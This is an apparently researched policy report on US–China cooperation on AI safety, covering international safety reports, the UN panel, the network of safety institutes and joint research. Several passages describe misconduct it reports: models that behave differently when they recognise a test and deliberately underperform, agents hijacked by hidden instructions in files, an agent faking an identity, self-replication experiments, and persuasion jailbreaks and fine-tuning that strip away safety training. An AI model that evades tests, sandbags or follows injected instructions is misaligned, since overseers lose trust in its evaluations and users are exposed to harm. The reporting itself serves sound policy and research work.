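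The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), appeared in January 2025 with 96 contributors. It covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, along with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

The field then moved too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two short updates. The October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributed the latest progress mainly to training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when they answer, rather than simply to larger models. The November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on safeguards, found that the number of companies publishing frameworks for managing severe risks had more than doubled during the year.

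The 2026 edition, which had more than 100 contributors, came out in February before a summit in India. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Dropping privacy also made the report more useful for US–China talks, because it was the one major risk category where Siddiqui and colleagues had found little overlap between American and Chinese documents.

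### The Chinese contributors

The same four people from mainland Chinese institutions appear to have worked on all three full editions, counting the interim report as one.

- **Yi Zeng**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was China's nominee to the advisory panel. He is also the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a board member of a national committee on AI governance, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025).
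- **Andrew Yao** and **Zhang Ya-Qin**, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers. Like Bengio, they convene IDAIS.
- **Kwan Yee Ng**, of Concordia AI in Beijing, was a member of the writing group. No other writer in these editions came from a mainland institution.

The 2026 edition lists the countries that nominated panel members, including China, but doesn't name the members. Zeng was still China's nominee in July 2025, when the British government last updated its public list. Yao and Zhang also advised on the October 2025 update, which had no writer based in China.

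Two people from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology worked on the interim report. Leila Khalatbari was one of the writers, and Pascale Fung, who later moved to Meta, was a senior adviser. Khalatbari also wrote for the January 2025 report. The 2026 report had no writers or senior advisers from Hong Kong institutions.

The table counts contributors by the institutions printed beside their names. It leaves out unclear cases and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, so the American figures are minimums.

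| Edition | All experts | Mainland Chinese institutions | American institutions | Government nominees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 75 | 4 | at least 20 | China and the US |
| January 2025 | 96 | 4 | at least 26 | China and the US |
| February 2026 | over 100 | 4 | at least 19 | China only |

The imbalance is greater among the people who draft the text. In January 2025, at least 14 writers were at American institutions, and Ng was the only one from mainland China. In 2026 there were at least ten. China's share is small for a country whose models are only some months behind American ones.

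However, the count is a poor measure of influence. It classifies people by where they work, so a Chinese citizen teaching at Berkeley counts as American. An adviser who sends 40 pages of comments counts the same as one who sends none, and the team doesn't publish whose comments changed the text. Some of the people who know Chinese AI policy best also work outside China, such as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who was one of the American writers in 2026.

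The Chinese contributors may matter more for the findings they can bring back to China than for what they add to the reports. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names both Yao and Zeng among the leaders of China's AI safety body, so they are well placed to tell officials which findings Chinese scientists have examined and accept. Officials would probably take a warning from them more seriously than the same warning from an American company, although the contributor lists don't show whether they have given one.

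Chinese companies have almost no part in the report. Zhipu was one of 14 industry reviewers of the January 2025 report. A year later, the 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese company. The United States had put Zhipu on its Entity List the month the 2025 report came out. The listing need not have ended Zhipu's role, because American export rules let authors send foreign reviewers a manuscript they intend to publish. Whatever the reason, the engineers who know how Chinese developers test their models had no formal chance to correct the later report's draft. This seems a bigger gap than the small number of Chinese professors.

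### Did the United States take part in the 2026 edition?

The American government commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* but declined to sign the final version, Bengio confirmed. It had nominated Saif Khan of the Commerce Department for the first two editions. The British government's membership list for the report, as updated in July 2025, still included Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, but the countries named in the published report did not include the United States.

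The Commerce Department has not publicly explained the decision. Officials may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international arrangements. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

Washington's refusal to support the report probably made little difference to the text, since American academics and companies contributed as before. It matters more for diplomacy. A shared report is useful in negotiations because neither side has to rely on the other's claims, but an American official who cites this one in talks with China is citing a document that their own government refused to support. China's support is also limited. It nominated a panel member, but the report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government behind it, so Beijing did not endorse any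 of the findings by taking part.

### A finding that concerns both countries

A main finding of the 2026 edition is that testing models before release has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often "distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment", and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. A model might refuse to write malicious code when it recognises a test and then write it for a customer. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills. Testers could then miss a dangerous ability until the model was in public use. Bengio said at the time that researchers had concluded the difference in behaviour was no coincidence from reading the intermediate reasoning that models write before they answer.

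This matters for the official talks because Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. If both countries used tests that models could recognise, comparing good results would falsely reassure them both. The problem is also fairly safe to discuss, since admitting that tests are unreliable doesn't reveal how capable a country's best model is.

Chinese laboratories had published relevant evidence before the 2026 edition, including Fudan's self-replication experiment and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests. The edition's opening list of key developments doesn't identify the laboratories behind its findings, so readers can't tell from it how much weight the writers gave Chinese tests. Several of the findings clearly rest on what developers disclosed. One is that companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, added safeguards against biological misuse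 in 2025 because of their own tests. Another, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, draws on companies' security analyses.

Chinese readers may distrust evidence that rests on an American company's private records. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in a spying campaign. A scientist in Beijing can't check that claim without those records, and has reason to be cautious about endorsing an accusation against the Chinese state. Including more Chinese test results in international safety reports would help, because Chinese officials could ask the laboratories about them directly.

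The next edition will have more Chinese material to draw on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) cites the 2026 edition, a set of safety tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the second version of the risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

### Working from published evidence

Writing a synthesis means reading papers and test reports, judging their methods and comparing their results. It involves no experiments, so contributors don't need access to anyone's models. A professor at Tsinghua who has never used a model can still see that a test of it had too few tasks to support its conclusion. Neither country's export rules restrict this work, because both exempt published research.

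This has a drawback, which showed in the January 2025 report. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for o3, an unreleased model. Bengio added a note explaining that o3 had beaten many human experts on some difficult tests, and had made a breakthrough on one that he had recently thought out of reach. Even as the report's chair, he had to rely on OpenAI's own results, and he had no public information about how o3 would perform in the real world. The note also discussed R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, as evidence that the cost of running such models could fall. R1's weights were public, so any laboratory could test DeepSeek's claims.

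Incidents are even harder to cover. If a model tries to get around its controls during an internal test and the company tells nobody, the writers can't include it, whether the company is in San Francisco or Hangzhou. The evidence also leans towards companies that publish a lot, so a developer that reports an alarming test result can look more dangerous than one that never ran the test.

The writers also can't keep up with new developments. The 2026 edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos and five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are an extreme case, because the writers could record the announcement but hardly assess it. Short updates reduce the delay but don't make companies disclose more.

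Confidential briefings from developers would fill some of these gaps. But American companies that refuse to sell API access in China would be unlikely to share secrets with a team that included researchers from Beijing, and Chinese companies might be just as wary of a secretariat partly inside the British government. To use such briefings, the organisers would have to exclude some contributors or give them different evidence from the rest. For now, relying on public material makes the report less complete but lets Chinese and American scientists work on the same text.

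### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026. They serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

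China and the United States have two members each. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab. The American members are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado, who specializes in language and computing. None of the four is a named contributor to any of the three full editions of the International AI Safety Report.

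The equal numbers of American and Chinese members are somewhat misleading. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that at least five members of other nationalities also work at American universities, including an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Latvian at Princeton. Counted by workplace, the United States has at least seven members and China has two.

The two governments took opposite positions on the panel. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States had already opposed all multilateral governance of AI at a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What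 the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

China voted for the scientific panel on AI, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Its representative asked the panel's members to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a core issue. That request fits China's wider diplomacy, in which it presents itself as the partner of developing countries. It also shows that a government can support such a panel for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

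The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting of governments in Geneva. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI systems can do. It covers seven areas, from security and the economy to human rights and child safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights the report's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel plans shorter papers on particular topics and a second annual report for May 2027.

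The two reports have different weaknesses for US–China cooperation on safety. The International AI Safety Report covers the dangers that worry both governments in more depth than the UN panel does, but it began as a British project and has few Chinese contributors. Most countries, including China, have formally approved the UN panel, but it covers so many topics that frontier risks get only part of its attention. The US government has withheld its support from both.

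The two reports largely agree on the dangers. Both describe gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release, and both warn that conclusive evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. Their agreement carries less weight because some of the same people were involved in both. Bengio leads both, and at least four other members of the UN panel have been writers, advisers or government nominees for the International AI Safety Report.

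## Why is China outside the network of AI safety institutes?

The international scientific reports mostly draw on tests that others have run, and government AI safety institutes run some of the most important ones. Since November 2024, ten of these institutes and similar offices have worked together on testing methods in an international network that does not include China. China had no national institute when the network began, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some founding members didn't have one either. China launched a counterpart in February 2025 and is still not a member.

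### From San Francisco to Seoul

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Other governments followed, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 a group of them agreed that their institutes should work together. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

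The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. They wanted to reach a common technical understanding of AI's risks and ways to reduce them, according to TIME's coverage of the launch. They can't impose rules on one another, and most can't impose them on companies. In 2024 the EU's AI Office was the only member that enforced regulation, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

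The American institute chaired the network at first. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in December the network also dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes fairly well what the members were already doing. The change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

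For China, the change in American aims matters more than the change of name. In February, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that those aims include promoting practices that "counter authoritarian influence". NIST didn't name China, but China seems the most likely target.

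The network is still active. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and finished their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Anyone, including Chinese testers, can read the guide, which covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. The members plan more guidance, particularly on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

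### What the members test together

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran three joint tests in its first year, mainly to compare methods. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their scores on school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to their software, which read the model's answers in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, almost level with the American 96.4. On a reading test, the American score was more than nine points above the British one, and the Americans had spent more time refining the instructions they gave the model.

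If three friendly institutes can disagree this much about one model, a Chinese laboratory and CAISI can too. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the two had found different behaviour or just used different settings.

The second exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In Mandarin and several other languages, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then supplied part of what the user asked for. Australia ran a separate set of the Mandarin tests to check whether a different computing setup changed the results.

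The third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, concerned AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cyberattacks.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore half, in which testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nothing could do real damage. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group required some judgment, such as a request to post tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password.

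The members divided the work mostly by language. France and Kenya contributed tasks, Singapore ran the main tests, and people in each participating country translated the material and marked the results in the languages they knew. Two further models also marked the results, to test whether AI could replace the human markers. South Korea and France also varied the models, the settings and the instructions to the AI markers.

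The agents did badly. A large closed model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed about 23 percent. Neither passed more than 57 percent in any language. The AI markers disagreed with the human ones in roughly a quarter of cases. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both AI markers were stricter than the humans. Small differences between languages mean little because each language had only 156 tasks and the test was run once. The low overall pass rates are more reliable, although the models were weak by today's standards and some failures came from clumsy tools or translations.

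A few agents also seemed to realise they were being tested. One invented an identity on an application for an American social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. This is an early, mild case of the problem Bengio and colleagues later highlighted in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

In the cyber half of the joint exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open-source models on public hacking challenges. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found that the agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. A tester who missed those faults could easily have underestimated the models' abilities.

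### What needed special access

This work used models that anyone could download and tests that anyone could read, except for the closed models in the Singapore half of the third exercise. The testers didn't name those models or mention any arrangement with their developers, so they probably had only API access. A Chinese team could have done nearly all of the same work, though an American developer's rules might have kept the team from using a closed model.

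The members that test unreleased models do so outside the network. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, the British and American institutes published early findings from their joint pre-release test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that testers could routinely get around its safeguards. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* reports that OpenAI had given both institutes early access to its o1 model that year. Tanner and colleagues report that by May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

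Companies arrange access to their unreleased models with particular governments. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published before the network launched, advised against extending these arrangements to all members, because even some core members might be unsuitable recipients of such sensitive information. China could therefore join the network without gaining access to any unreleased American model, a point often missed in debates about its membership.

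### Who was invited in 2024

Chinese officials attended both the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but China wasn't among the governments that agreed in Seoul to build the network. In September 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the organisers were still working out which scientists might come to the San Francisco meeting. She named AI-assisted bioterrorism and the use of AI in nuclear weapons as risks that every country should want to prevent. Individual Chinese experts ultimately joined some sessions, but China had no formal place.

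No one has published a full account of why China is outside the network. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, collects observers' private guesses. Chinese ministries may have been slow to agree on who should run an institute. The network's organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have held off announcing an institute because they feared the embarrassment of not being invited to join.

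The first explanation has some support, since several Chinese groups were competing for the role in 2024 and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. But the network also accepts "government mandated offices", which allowed Kenya and Australia to become founding members even though CSIS had noted shortly before the launch that neither had clearly said whether it would set up an institute. China could have nominated such an office if the other members had wanted it there.

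Some Americans clearly did not want China in the network. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the San Francisco meeting in a recorded speech that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". That week, a congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. Other members' views are less clear. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant, and pointed out that members might share less if a rival were present. The members probably avoided an argument over admitting China because it had no institute.

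### The institute China built

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister, said that China had set up the association with government support and that it was equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes.

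CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions. DigiChina lists them as Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Forming a coalition let the government avoid choosing among the rival groups. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does test models, is not on the list, although its director, Yi Zeng, helped build CnAISDA.

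*Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed study of CnAISDA. It concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, with a secondary role advising the government. In June 2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

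The table compares it with the British and American institutes. The entries for CnAISDA describe it in mid-2025, and it may have grown since.

| | CnAISDA | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A coalition of eight institutions with government support | A centre within the US Commerce Department | Part of Britain's science and technology department |
| Does it test frontier models itself? | No, though some of its members do | Yes | Yes |
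| Access to unreleased models | None known | Voluntary agreements with five American developers | Early access to some American models |
| Resources | No separate staff or budget apparent | Roughly $10 million a year in 2024 | About £50 million a year and over 100 staff |
| Can it block a release? | No | No | No |

Like CnAISDA, CAISI lacks authority over companies. Its mandate is to write guidelines, measure the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. Tanner and colleagues add that the executive order of June 2026 chose the Treasury and two security agencies to lead on early government access to new models, and gave NIST a consultative role. Nobody has explained how CAISI's own agreements fit into this arrangement.

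The main difference between CnAISDA and the British and American institutes is that the institutes employ people who test models. An engineer at UK AISI who wants to discuss a flaw in a test can call someone at CAISI who has run it. To have the same conversation in China, the engineer would need to find the right person at the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, though CnAISDA could make the introduction. CnAISDA's being a coalition is not an obstacle in itself, since Canada and France, both members of the network, also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

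### Should the members admit China?

The best reason to admit China is that its companies make the strongest open-weight models. Guidance on testing will have less effect if the developers of those models and the Chinese institutions that test them had no say in it. Adan and colleagues argue that wider membership would make safety standards more consistent between countries. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls China's exclusion unfortunate.

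Chinese testers would also bring skills the network lacks. Its members had to find their own Mandarin speakers to judge whether a model's answer was harmful, and Vij and colleagues concluded that prompts need to be adapted to each culture, not just translated literally. A team in Shanghai could do this better than one in Canberra. The Shanghai team might also disagree with the members about what counts as harm, since Chinese rules treat some political content as a safety problem. The members would need to keep tests for political content separate from tests for harms such as fraud.

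The case against including China rests mainly on security. Testers looking for dangerous abilities use *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A good elicitation technique can also make a model more useful, so institutes may not want to give it to a rival. Tests for cyber or biological dangers can involve classified information. Adan and colleagues suggest that only institutes whose governments already share intelligence should exchange those methods. They also warn that companies might refuse voluntary testing if they expected the results to be shared more widely.

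CnAISDA's membership adds to these worries. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development in the coalition, and they report that it provides testing services to the military industry. An American official could fairly ask who would see information shared with CnAISDA.

Admitting China might also lead the United States to leave, because CAISI says it takes part in the network to counter authoritarian influence. The network would then lose the government with the best access to leading developers. The effect would be limited, however, because the United States is not listed among the participants in the second or third joint test and shares its most sensitive work with Britain directly.

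Security is a strong reason to exclude China from unpublished tests of dangerous abilities, but a weak reason to exclude it from most of what the network has done together. A rival gains little from helping to find out why two scores for Llama 3.1 differ. But because the members publish their guidance, China loses less by staying outside. It mainly misses the chance to influence that guidance before it comes out and the conversations in which testers compare logs and admit mistakes. Those conversations would probably become more guarded if CnAISDA joined them.

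### Arrangements short of membership

Adan and colleagues proposed a tiered network. Core members would vote and see everything the network shared. Associate members could join working groups and see some of the material, but not vote. An observer could be a single university or laboratory, invited for one project. China could be an associate, or a few Chinese institutions could be observers. The network has not announced any such tiers. It came closest to trying this when Chinese experts attended its meeting in San Francisco. Earlier, in a similar compromise, Chinese officials were invited to some of the meetings at Bletchley but not others.

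The US and China could also work together only on methods, through the exchange of best practices that MacCarthy and Schonander favour. Holding it in their bilateral dialogue would avoid the question of China's membership in the network, and other countries could join the exchange later. The two governments haven't shown that such an exchange has begun.

China is also seeking its own partners. In July 2026, CAICT launched an initiative at a UN technology summit in Geneva, inviting organisations around the world to pool their tests and testing resources. The network's members could send a technician to such a project without admitting China to the network. If they stay away, a second set of testing methods may develop, with scores that don't match those from the network's methods.

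Singapore is the obvious go-between. It led much of the network's joint testing, and Singer and colleagues report that it has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Britain has also approached Chinese organisations. Singapore could run an agreed test with a Chinese partner and again with the network, then help both sides find out why the results differ. The prompts from the second joint test are already public in the files of Project Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software (unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name), so a laboratory in Beijing can download them and repeat the test.

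Nobody has publicly tried using Singapore as a full go-between that carries results between the two sides. This would work for public models and tests, but it would be much less useful for secret ones, because Singapore couldn't pass on another institute's material without permission and each side might suspect that it was getting incomplete information. A go-between also adds delay, which matters far more for a warning than for a testing guide.

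### Where China does have a seat

In a document they presented in Paris, CnAISDA's founders described the United Nations as the central platform for discussing AI governance, with institutes sharing good practice alongside it. The UN now has such a platform, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and the UN's scientific panel presented its report there.

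Equal access led to a broad agenda. Tanner and colleagues report that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Some participants in a later private discussion praised the meeting for giving poorer countries a real say, but others found it abstract. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Diplomats can use it to agree on broad aims, but it is unsuited to technical work such as debugging a test.

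The United States took part at working level, although it opposes multilateral governance of AI. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. American and Chinese officials could therefore both speak there, which they can't do in the network, but the US government had shown little interest in giving the UN a larger role.

China has meanwhile been building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted it later that year at an Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. A year after Li's proposal, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as the provisional headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, so safety testing may be a small part of its work.

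The US government doesn't seem to have issued a formal position on the Chinese organisation, but it is unlikely to join because it generally opposes multilateral governance. It has been gathering partners separately, and in June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI at a Washington summit on securing supply chains for chips and minerals. MacCarthy and Schonander think the Chinese organisation and any American-led coalition should stay apart from the US–China talks on risk. That would protect the talks from a contest over global leadership on AI, but it would also leave the two countries' testers without a regular place to meet unless the bilateral dialogue provides one.

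## Which safety research can be done jointly without access to the other side's models?

Scientists in the two countries can do useful work together without a common institute or access to each other's models. They can agree on what counts as an AI accident, write a test that each team runs on its own models, or prove a theorem about how to supervise a powerful system. But some of these projects would give a rival something valuable. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to identify which ones.

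### Four risks and four kinds of work

They began with four ways in which joint safety research could backfire.

- **Faster progress everywhere:** work meant to make AI safer could also make it more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- **A relative gain for the rival:** the side that is behind could learn more from the project than the side that is ahead.
- **Leaks of other secrets:** a study of how AI might attack a country's power grid needs detailed knowledge of the grid.
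- **Openings for sabotage:** a partner could hide a flaw, or *backdoor*, in software that both sides use, or misuse computers lent for the project.

They then judged how far each risk applies to four kinds of work. Verification research studies ways to check claims about a model, a training run or a data centre. Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's rules for when to hold back a release. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of models.

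| Area | Faster progress everywhere | Relative gain for the rival | Leaks of other secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

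Verification is well suited to joint research because it checks a statement that someone has already chosen to make. An inspector can confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing without learning how the developer trained the model or what the model can do. Protocols are even better suited because they mostly contain what both sides already know.

Evaluations are riskier because the elicitation techniques that testers rely on can also improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tests and was later built into some developers' products. Shared infrastructure poses a different risk, since a partner could use a computing cluster meant for safety experiments to train a harmful model.

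Even work rated low-risk carries some risk. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its owner protects it, and a partner who helped write a verification tool could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also note that governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries, and could do the same with safety protocols.

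These ratings are expert judgments that the 22 authors reached by reasoning from examples and some basic game theory. They didn't trace what leaked from past joint projects or ask independent panels to rate the same proposals, and "minimal" doesn't correspond to any number. None of them lists a Chinese institution as an employer, and two work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings and so has a stake in cooperation. They also didn't assess the benefits. Protocols might look safest partly because a written procedure has little effect until someone follows it.

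The four areas also seem too broad to show which projects are safe. The network of AI safety institutes ran an evaluation that gave public questions to Llama 3.1, a public model, and the testers revealed almost nothing sensitive. A verification project that required engineers to explain the security features of their newest chips could reveal a lot. A project's subject probably matters more than its area. Bucknall and colleagues partly accept this, since they say rivals could test models for false or biased answers without the dangers of testing them for cyberattacks.

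In the early 1960s, the United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for *permissive action links*, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, whereas few AI safety techniques are as easy to separate from the system they protect.

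### How much joint research already exists

China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to co-authorship figures that Bucknall and colleagues took from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the figures can't show whether China kept its lead then. They also counted a paper with American, Chinese and British authors as both a US–China and a US–UK paper, so some of the US–China papers had authors from other countries too.

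More recent figures suggest that joint work continues but is a small part of the total. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) reports that researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade. Will Knight, a journalist at WIRED, used an AI coding tool to analyse 5,290 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 (2.7 percent) involved laboratories in both countries. In 2024, the count was 134 out of 4,497 (3.0 percent). Both sets of figures cover AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about safety research.

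China's rank as a research partner of the United States also depends on what counts as safety. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, finds only 13 papers with both American and Chinese authors. American researchers wrote more papers with partners in Britain (29), Canada (17) and Germany (14). China's partnership with the United States seems to be stronger in technical work than in research on fairness.

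American researchers have many more potential Chinese partners than they used to. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, organisations in China contributed to 6,772 English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024, compared with 11,829 for the United States. Over that period, annual output grew by 365 percent in China and 66 percent in the United States. American articles averaged 48 citations and Chinese articles 36. The observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks Tsinghua as the fifth-largest producer, and the other nine in the top ten are American.

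Two joint papers are examples of this research. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The team further trained eight open-weight models, some American and some Chinese, on about 100 harmful examples. An hour on a single chip was enough to undo much of a model's safety training, and the model stayed as useful as before for ordinary requests.

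Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing and three American universities wrote *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024). They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to authority, and used them to reword harmful requests. Within ten attempts, the reworded requests succeeded more than 92 percent of the time against GPT-4 and two other models. Testing GPT-4 required only API access. OpenAI has since blocked API traffic from China, but the American members of such a team could still run the GPT-4 tests and send the results to Beijing.

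Researchers in the two countries also reach similar findings without working together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites Western and Chinese experiments on whether models can copy themselves to other computers. Fudan University published one in 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute published a set of tests in 2025, and the American group Palisade Research followed in 2026. Their results are hard to compare because each team built its own test, though a common test would have required very few resources.

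### Where the two sides already agree

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a joint product that sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the first edition in April 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

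Song and colleagues also identified "areas of mutual interest", where developers would gain from sharing results even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. These include deciding how much risk is too much and warning others that a new system could help criminals. However, they thought methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities in a model could be too sensitive to share.

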